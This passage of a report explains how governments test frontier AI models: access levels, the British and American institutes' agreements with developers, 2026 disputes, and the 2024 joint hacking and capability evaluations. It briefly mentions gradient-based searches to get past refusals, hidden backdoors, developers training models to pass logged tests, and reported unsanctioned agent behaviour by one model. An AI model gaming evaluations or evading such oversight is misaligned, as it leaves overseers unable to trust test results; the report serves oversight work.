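# What access governments get when they test AI models, and what verifying a treaty would need

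## Kinds of access, and the institutes that ask for it

Since 2023 governments have tested advanced AI models, often before the public can use them. Britain and the United States each announced an institute for this work in autumn 2023. Both institutes rely on agreements with the companies that develop the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An international treaty limiting AI development would need outsiders to check whether the parties keep to the limits. Testers and treaty inspectors both depend on access, which means what a developer lets them see, run, change or take away, and for how long.

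### What a developer can show or withhold

A modern AI model consists mainly of numbers, often many billions of them, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and a program measures the error in the prediction. The program uses that error to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and then adjusts the weights. After a vast number of these steps, the weights hold patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British institute, defines machine learning by this absence of hand-written rules. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during the training run. Further training then teaches the model to follow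 instructions and refuse harmful requests. Developers can also keep a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse.

The finished weights are files, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model, copy it or train it further. Developers of the strongest closed models keep the files on their own servers and let customers send text to the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another.

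When a question reaches the server, software turns it into numbers and passes them through the model's layers. The intermediate values are called activations. The model then assigns a score, or logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, and repeats the process for the next one. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The developer also adds a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, and classifiers, which screen the model's inputs and outputs.

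An ordinary customer sees little besides the model's final text. The developer can grant or withhold access to each of the other layers separately. It also holds records, such as the training data and the results of its own tests, that no amount of querying the model would reliably reveal.

### Three dimensions of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts these choices along three dimensions: access to the model, information about the model, and time. The scheme draws on published test reports, existing standards and research on models whose weights anyone can download.

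Their scheme divides information into four groups: training data, the configuration in which the model will run, the developer's internal tests, and its safety measures. A developer can disclose a little or a lot in each group. For training data, the least it can offer is a list of the topics it excluded and the dual-use topics it kept, such as virology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The most it can offer is the detailed make-up of the dataset and a way for testers to search the data under controls. For internal tests, disclosure ranges from a bare assurance to full reports with transcripts. OpenAI once gave METR, an independent evaluator, a bare assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

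*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also treated information as a separate kind of access. It called this "outside-the-box" access and included source code and documentation. The four groups of 2026 leave out source code. That is reasonable for testing dangerous capabilities, but someone checking how a developer trained a model would want the code.

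The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations. Testers have often had much less time. External testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. With three weeks or less, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer access ties up the developer's staff and may delay a release. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so that the public receives a different version from the one tested.

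More access along one dimension can partly make up for less along another. A tester short of time learns more from each query if the developer also reveals the model's probabilities. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find through queries alone, even for a tester who has the full dataset. Similarly, a tester with only five days can make little use of a large set of documents.

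### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The names for levels of access come from software testing. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs and reads outputs. For example, a tester might count how often a model succeeds in a hundred attempts to break into a practice server. The tester can learn much more if the developer supplies the helpful-only version, shows the chain of thought or switches off the filters. Charnock and colleagues still class all of this as black-box, because the tester sees only the model's text.

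Grey-box access also lets testers see some of a model's internals, or change them in limited ways. A common example is access to log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in a thousand tries. A black-box tester who asks a hundred times has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). A tester who can read the probabilities can see the 0.001 probability in a single query. Real answers are longer and the calculation is harder, but the tester has the same kind of advantage.

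White-box access lets a tester inspect and change all of a model's internals. The tester can then use gradients to search for an input that gets past the model's refusals. They compute which change to the input would most raise the probability of the forbidden answer, make that change, and repeat, rather than guessing at wordings. Casper and colleagues list this technique among those that black-box access rules out.

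The two papers draw the boundaries between kinds of access differently, so the meaning of a statement about access depends on whose definitions it uses. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which means training a model further on one's own data, as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, and call it white-box only when the tester also sets the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training.

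The two definitions also differ on whether testers can hold a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues include the ability to copy the weights in full white-box access. They use "de facto white-box" access for cases where testers can run any process they like on the model through an interface but cannot take a copy. Charnock and colleagues describe white-box access by what a tester can do to the model, and they point out that an API can provide it while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Testers reported to have had "white-box access" may therefore never have held the weights.

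Developers have reasons to be cautious about granting any access beyond plain queries. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture to someone who analyses enough of them, and deeper access could in some cases help an attacker reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and logs of what testers did.

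### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make arrangements easier to compare. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries; checkpoints; helpful-only version; chain of thought; filters on or off | Topics in and out of the training data; system prompt; brief statements about internal tests; design and performance of filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk |
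| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control of sampling, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds tool and sampling settings, and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters, and fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Adds a breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports with transcripts, filter thresholds and rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or cases where the decision to release depends on the result |

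Charnock and colleagues mean the levels as an interpretation of the European code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in detail. They match AL1 to the code's phrase "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that other interpretations are possible, and that they could judge current practice only from what companies and testers had published.

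Even the lowest level, AL1, requires more access than some testers got. A one-week window is too short for AL1 whatever else the developer provides, so "best practice" here describes the code's standard better than developers' habits. Developers had already offered several components of AL2 at various times, including log-probabilities and fine-tuning on custom data. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly achievable because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to deal with any that remain. They found no precedent for AL3; as of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

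### The British and American institutes

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and backed with an initial £100 million. The Prime Minister announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee from Donelan (2023), then the technology secretary. On 2 November, Donelan published the institute's functions and the Taskforce became the institute. Under its founding paper, the institute would test advanced AI systems, do safety research, and help companies, governments and researchers exchange information. It would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe", or bear responsibility for decisions to release one.

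The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025; the initials UK AISI fit both names. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked the new name to a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the press release, which said the institute would not focus on bias, because the founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to test. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, a central government department.

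The United States announced its institute in the same week as the British founding paper. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) dates the announcement to 1 November 2023. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists its tasks as developing standards for testing, providing environments in which researchers could evaluate new risks, and cooperating with its British counterpart.

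Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, and it stayed within NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations". Testing continued under CAISI, which was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also took on assessing AI systems from rival countries.

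The center's name changed again after President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order binds all executive departments and agencies. Two weeks later, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) called the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

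CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. At the time, the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A tester with few staff can make less use of access, and outsiders learn nothing from unpublished results.

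### Testing a model and verifying a promise

The British founding paper describes an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties, and explicitly not a "pass/fail test". Testers ask, for example, how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, or how easily a user can get around its safeguards. Their answers can be useful even if they are uncertain or apply only to the version and settings tested.

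A treaty verifier checks whether states have kept a promise, which means establishing whether each party's declaration is true and complete. Suppose a group of states agrees that nobody will train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing. A tester with a month of white-box access to one model could learn a great deal about its abilities and still be unable to say how much computing went into training it. The tester would know even less about a second model in a data centre that its owner had never disclosed.

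Testing models and verifying a treaty overlap when the treaty limits what models can do. If a treaty banned models that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, inspectors would need tests much like those that UK AISI and CAISI have run. They would also need some assurance that the model they test is the one the party uses, and a way to find models that nobody submitted for testing.

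## The British and American agreements and who could refuse

Inspectors under a treaty could cite an obligation that each party had accepted. The British and American institutes had no such obligation to cite when they began, so they asked for access and the developers decided what to give. By 2026 the White House also had a say in which foreign governments could test an American model.

### Britain's deal of 2023

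In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. He persuaded all three to let British officials test their newest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which calls the agreement the first of its kind. In a speech in London that June, Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes.

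The government and the companies had negotiated that phrase without settling what it meant in practice. "Early" did not specify a number of days, and a developer could give "priority" access after release by moving British researchers to the front of the queue for a model already on sale. Officials also did not know where the models would run. They might receive the weights, a model on government computers secure enough for questions about classified subjects, or only a link to a model on the company's servers, where its staff could watch the tests.

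Holding the weights would have let Britain test a model for as long as it liked and keep its test questions private. If it had only a link to the model, the developer could end its access by closing the account.

Britain asked the companies for their models' weights, and they refused to consider it. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and a company that gave them to one government would find it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. The companies had also spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and a copy on government computers would have given thieves another place to steal them from. The government soon concluded that it could run the tests it planned through a chat interface, and it dropped the request. TIME reports that officials privately conceded they should never have asked, and that they came to think staying on good terms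 with the companies was more important than pressing them.

The conclusion about chat interfaces was reasonable for the tests Britain planned in 2023, which were mostly meant to find out whether a model would give dangerous help, but it does not hold for every kind of test. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that it takes far more resources to be confident that a model lacks a dangerous behaviour, and that only the developers could run some of the necessary experiments at the level of access the institute had at the time. The institute also lacked the equipment and expertise to study the weights of the most advanced models. Irving said that if the institute came to need the weights, "we will ask again, more intensely".

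### The compromise on logs and secrets

When tests ran on a developer's servers, the company could record the questions. Some researchers worried that it could then train its model to pass the test while the unsafe behaviour remained. The questions could also give away secrets, because a detailed question about a weapon shows what the person asking already knows.

The developers agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to enter classified information, and worked around this limit by using substitutes. In Irving's example, a tester asks for help with a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Irving reasoned that if the model can design advanced experiments or give detailed advice for the harmless virus, it can do the same for the dangerous one.

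The substitution works well for testing general laboratory skill. It works less well when the danger lies in one particular fact, such as a step that applies only to the dangerous virus, because a question about the harmless one doesn't test for it. It can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If the developer has removed material on dangerous viruses from the training data, the model would do better on the substitute questions than on questions about the dangerous virus.

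Testers had to take the promise about logs on trust, because they cannot tell from a server's reply whether it has stored their query. The promise is also hard to reconcile with deeper access, since Charnock and colleagues count logs of testers' activity among the protections for developers that grant it. A government that wants both secret queries and deeper access therefore has to find some other protection for the developer, or run the tests on computers that neither side controls alone.

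### Did the developers keep the promise?

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given Britain access to their models before release. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models, and four people close to the matter told Politico that neither company had let the institute test them first. Anthropic had released models that March without a British test beforehand. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said the company was working with the institute on how such testing could be done, and called it "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies facing burdensome requirements in every jurisdiction and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

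Many people concluded that the companies had broken a promise, but others questioned what the companies had promised. The plan that governments and companies endorsed at Britain's AI summit in November 2023 does not appear to commit any named company to submitting its future models for testing. The main public evidence of a firm promise was Sunak's announcement, and as prime minister he had reason to describe the deal generously. But people who worked on AI policy, including some at the institute, believed that the companies had made such a commitment, and the companies did not publicly correct them.

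One participant in an online discussion also disputed Politico's facts, and reported hearing privately from people at the institute and at a developer that the article was badly wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. Secrecy about unreleased models reportedly prevented a fuller explanation. This account is anonymous and second-hand, so it is weak evidence.

By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. TIME names the three as Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Only Gemini Ultra came out before Politico's article, so the known cases fit Politico's account of OpenAI and Anthropic as of April 2024, although there may have been other tests that nobody has disclosed. Both companies gave Britain early access within a year of the article. Because no terms were published,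 nobody outside the talks could say whether the companies were meeting an earlier commitment late or granting access they had never promised.

### The American memoranda

On 29 August 2024 the American institute announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for the institute to get access to "major new models" before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks together, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

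This was more definite than Britain's 2023 wording because it said access would begin before release. But a NIST spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities" as the reason for withholding the two memoranda, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. Outsiders therefore could not learn what made a model "major", how many days the testers would have, whether they could publish a finding the company disliked, or how either side could end the arrangement. A company may have good reason to keep details of an unreleased product secret, but it is harder to see how publishing a minimum number of testing days would harm it commercially.

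In May 2026 the institute, renamed CAISI under the Trump administration, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Neither this announcement nor the one in 2024 named Meta, which had cited its relationship with the American institute when explaining its position on British testing.

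CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total includes evaluations done after release, and NIST gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how often CAISI saw a model early enough to influence its release. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of government could take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security specialists, regularly gave feedback.

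The new agreements also support testing in classified environments. This goes beyond the British compromise of 2023, under which testers had to keep secrets out of their questions. In a classified setting, a specialist can ask about the actual weapon and compare the answer with what the government knows. NIST did not explain how testers would get access to the model there, and the phrase "classified environments" covers two very different concessions. The developer might install the model on government machines, which would put a copy of the weights under government guard, or it might connect a secure site to its own servers.

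### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It directed agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for seeing powerful models before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes how the framework would work. It starts with a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and decides whether a model's ability is high enough to make it a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release, under protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The order then envisages a release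 to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, before the public release.

This access is limited in two ways. The 30 days are a maximum, whereas the European code's 20 business days are meant to be enough for most evaluations. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but had no special skill at breaking into computers would fall outside the framework, and CAISI would have to rely on its own agreements to test it.

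The order expressly rules out using its text to create mandatory licensing or clearance for new models, and it sets no penalty for a company that declines to take part. Levi and colleagues warn, however, that such a company may find it harder to compete for government contracts, get early help from federal cybersecurity programmes, or be chosen as a trusted partner for other companies' models.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to a White House official in August, the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline and had begun talks on next steps. Much of the framework remains closed to the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order gives no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It also objects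 that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres as assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Some of this should arguably stay secret. Developers could train for a published hacking test, and an adversary might learn from a published threshold which abilities American agencies fear. Neither reason applies to the criteria for a trusted partner, which concern companies rather than test questions.

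### Export controls in the same month

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the US Commerce Department used a stronger tool, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Export controls are rules on what companies may supply to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's account of the episode, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

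The restrictions formally applied to foreign users, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The government said it was concerned about a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially narrow. The dispute ended after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access to its models, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

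That outcome changes what "voluntary" means in the United States. No American law required Anthropic to submit a model for testing, but the government could stop the company from selling its best products, and Anthropic offered more access while that ban was in force. Lawfare calls the overall result a licensing system in practice. One episode is weak evidence for a whole system, but any developer now considering whether to refuse an American request for access has to take it into account. The British government had no comparable power over the same companies.

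### Claude Mythos 5.1

Britain's arrangement did not guarantee that UK AISI could test models before launch. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards for a limited set of approved organisations, without first giving it to UK AISI for testing. The Financial Times reported that similar American organisations did get access, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American technology companies.

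IT Pro describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release tests. That is true only for the period after Anthropic began to take part, because Politico reported in 2024 that the company had released models without a British test. The institute had tested Mythos 5 in April 2026. When asked about the omission, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had completed a pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week.

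On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had announced that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

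The American official said the policy was to test every new frontier model in the United States first. If so, the policy had not always shut Britain out, because UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release that same month. Under such a rule, British testers get access before release only if the developer waits for both countries to test. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then declined twice in a month to submit a model to UK AISI.

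On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times carried Reuters' account of the news in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment. The reversal allowed developers to give Britain access but did not require it, so they could still refuse.

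### The argument over a legal duty

British governments have discussed a legal footing for the AI Security Institute since before the dispute. In its 2024 election campaign, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave much the same answer in October 2025 when asked about binding regulatory functions for the institute. Under this approach a medical regulator, for instance, checks a medical product, but nobody gets the right to examine a general-purpose model before its developer releases it.

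The British government's position shifted over the autumn of 2026. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that ministers in early October were still struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover. Later that month, the government added a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would allow it to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, noted that this would give ministers very broad discretion.

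The clause had only been tabled, and in November the institute still had no statutory power to access models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judged the institute highly effective and credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but they considered its way of working under threat because it depends on companies' goodwill. A day later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's rules. It listed the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims and the lack of a power to stop a dangerous activity as separate gaps. An institute with a right to test a model could still have no right to see how the developer trained it and no means of delaying its release.

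On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to warn about the pace of AI development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages from the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). In the first, the directors say that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. In the second, they warn that AI may outpace people's "ability to oversee and control" it if development continues as it is, but stress that they remain highly uncertain. The institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these methods will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI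 could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

The warning is relevant to access, although those passages do not mention it. If companies use unreleased models to build the next ones, some of the risk arises before any release, and governments with a right to test models shortly before they go on sale would be too late to catch it.

Burnham answered with four principles for talks among the G20 countries, whose presidency Britain was about to take over. Three were that humans should keep control of AI at every level, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and that governments should direct AI toward the public good. The fourth was independent verification by experts, who might work inside the companies. People stationed at a developer could see far more than people sending queries to its server. But Burnham offered this as a starting point for discussion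 and did not say whether a company could turn the experts away.

### Whether to rely on consent

Defenders of voluntary access can point to a good deal of evidence. Sunak obtained a promise within a single meeting, and the institute tested 16 models in little more than a year. By contrast, more than two years after Labour promised binding rules, the institute still had no legal right of access to models. Britain also had little jurisdiction over companies based mainly in the United States, so it got more access by asking than it could have got through a British law at the time. In the United States, CAISI received unreleased models and versions without safeguards under agreements that no statute required.

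Companies that consent to testing may also be more open with the testers. Under a legal duty, a company's lawyers have reason to hand over only what the statute names, whereas engineers who regard the testers as colleagues may explain an odd result or suggest where to look. Nobody has measured this effect, and doing so would probably require a country that had tried both systems. Cooperation did not always stop testers from publishing what they found. In 2026 UK AISI published an account of what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had given it.

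The case against starts from the same events. The developers decided that Britain would not get the weights, and they chose which models to submit and when. Irving acknowledged that this affects the institute, saying "We want to preserve our relationships with labs" and that the effect is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". TIME found that the institute, citing security and intellectual property, often published neither its results nor what the companies had done about them. Those reasons may be genuine, but readers cannot tell whether the institute was instead trying to keep a company friendly. Evaluators outside government face the same problem over what they may publish. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that one evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe.

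Voluntary testing also skews the sample, because a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline. Governments then know most about the developers most willing to be examined. This is a nuisance for testers, but it would make treaty verification unworkable, because a verifier most needs to examine the parties that have something to hide.

A law could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum, such as which models a developer must submit and for how long, and leaving deeper cooperation to agreement. The minimum would protect the institute from sudden exclusion and let testers publish criticism without risking access to the next model. It would not supply the staff and equipment that a closer examination needs, or settle the conflict that the events of 2026 exposed. If Britain ordered an American company to submit a model while American export controls forbade it, the company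 would have to break one country's law, probably Britain's. A British right of access to American models therefore depends on the American government's willingness to allow it.

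## Querying a model for a limited time: the joint tests of 2024

In autumn 2024 the British and American institutes used their agreements to test two models together before release: an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. They gave each developer their first findings before the release. A few weeks later they published US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, which are summaries, each accompanied by a long technical report.

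### What the institutes received

The institutes had access to both models for what they called a "limited period." They did not say how many days, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the work the deadline cut short.

The version of o1 that the testers received made errors when calling software tools and formatting its output, so they rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that a version better adapted to using tools might do better on many of the tests. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. The missing safeguards are less of a problem for measuring abilities, because a model with fewer safeguards is less likely to refuse a task.

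The institutes made no claim about any other version of o1. They also wrote that nobody should take the results as a sign that either model was safe or suitable for release.

The testers also ran the same tests on models already available to the public, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a new model does no better than one that has been on sale for months, releasing it probably adds little of the danger that the test measures.

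### From a model to an agent

A model produces only text, so the institutes built software that turned its text into actions. They called the combination an agent. In each attempt at a task, the agent went through a loop:

1. The software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, with a record of every step so far.
2. The model replied with a proposed action, usually after some written reasoning.
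3. The software converted the proposal into a command and ran it in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.
4. The software added the result to the record and went back to the first step, until the model solved the task or used up its allowance.

The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a way to submit an answer. For hacking tasks, the testers added Ghidra, a program for taking compiled software apart, and used a version of Linux that comes with security tools.

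Most of the hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges. The designer hides a random string of characters, the flag, in a target system, and the agent has to break in and read it. Since nobody can realistically guess the string, a program can score the attempts. British prompts often gave the model little more than the flag's location.

Before the scored runs, staff tried the agent on separate practice tasks, read the logs and corrected the prompts and environments. Using separate tasks prevents testers from tuning an agent to the scored questions. With o1, some faults remained after the first full run, so the testers went back to the practice tasks and then reran the whole set.

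US AISI tested the models' hacking skills with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional competitions. Each model got ten attempts at each challenge. An attempt failed if the model produced 100 messages without submitting the flag.

Testing an agent repeatedly on each task produces two scores. Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that succeed, and pass@10 is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in ten attempts. If an agent solves one task every time, a second task once in ten attempts and a third task never, its pass@1 is about 37 percent and its pass@10 is about 67 percent. Pass@10 suits hacking because an attacker can easily see whether a break-in has worked and can try again if it has not.

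### The scores

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking tasks (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
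| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The hacking rows show pass@10, and the other rows show average results for single attempts. In the machine-learning row, 0 percent means no improvement and 100 percent means matching the best improvement humans had made.

o1 stood out only on Cybench, where it solved 18 of the 40 tasks and the best comparison model solved 14. It solved every task that any comparison model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, although the fastest human team had needed 42 minutes for it. Another it solved only once.

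UK AISI used 47 challenges, including 32 that its staff and outside experts had written privately. Reviewers rated each challenge by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience. o1 did somewhat worse than the upgraded Sonnet at both levels. A summary in the full report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46 percent, but the results section and the shorter published summary both give 36 percent. UK AISI also tested both models on biology but withheld the results.

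These differences are less precise than they look. The upgraded Sonnet was the model under test in the first exercise and a comparison model in the second, and its apprentice score rose from 36 to 46 percent between the two. The first exercise had only 14 apprentice tasks and the second had 13, so the rise amounts to about one task.

Scores on the machine-learning test moved the other way. On the eight tasks that appear in the detailed results of both reports, the upgraded Sonnet's average fell from 58 to 49 percent and the older Sonnet's from 44 to 30 percent. The older model had been on public sale throughout. US AISI had changed the limits on messages and running time between the exercises, and chance probably contributed too. A ten-point gap between two models in a single exercise is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable.

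Some low scores may reflect faults in the early version of o1. One set of British tasks required the agent to use tools that sometimes gave wrong results and to notice the errors. o1 succeeded in 24 percent of attempts, compared with 73 percent for its predecessor, o1-preview. The trouble with tool-calling is a plausible cause, but the institutes did not establish why o1 scored lower.

### Why success proves more than failure

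When an agent submits the right flag, testers know that the model can solve that task with those tools, even if it later fails. But the model may have seen a published solution during training. In the Sonnet exercise, UK AISI found slightly lower scores on its private tasks than on public ones, which would fit that explanation, but it had too few tasks to be sure. Practice targets are also easier to attack than a company network with people defending it.

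A failure is much harder to interpret. In the first exercise, the upgraded Sonnet solved "my first pwnie", one of the easier British challenges, and the older Sonnet did not. In the second, each Sonnet solved it once in ten attempts, while o1 failed all ten. Anyone who had seen only the first exercise could have concluded that the older model was unable to solve it.

Chance alone could produce such results. If an agent has the same probability p of succeeding in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 and n = 10, this is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. So even if o1 were exactly as good at the task as the two Sonnets, it would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time.

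The same formula shows how high a success rate the failures leave open. By convention, testers keep every value of p for which a run of failures this long would have had at least a 5 percent chance of happening. For ten failures, the highest such value solves

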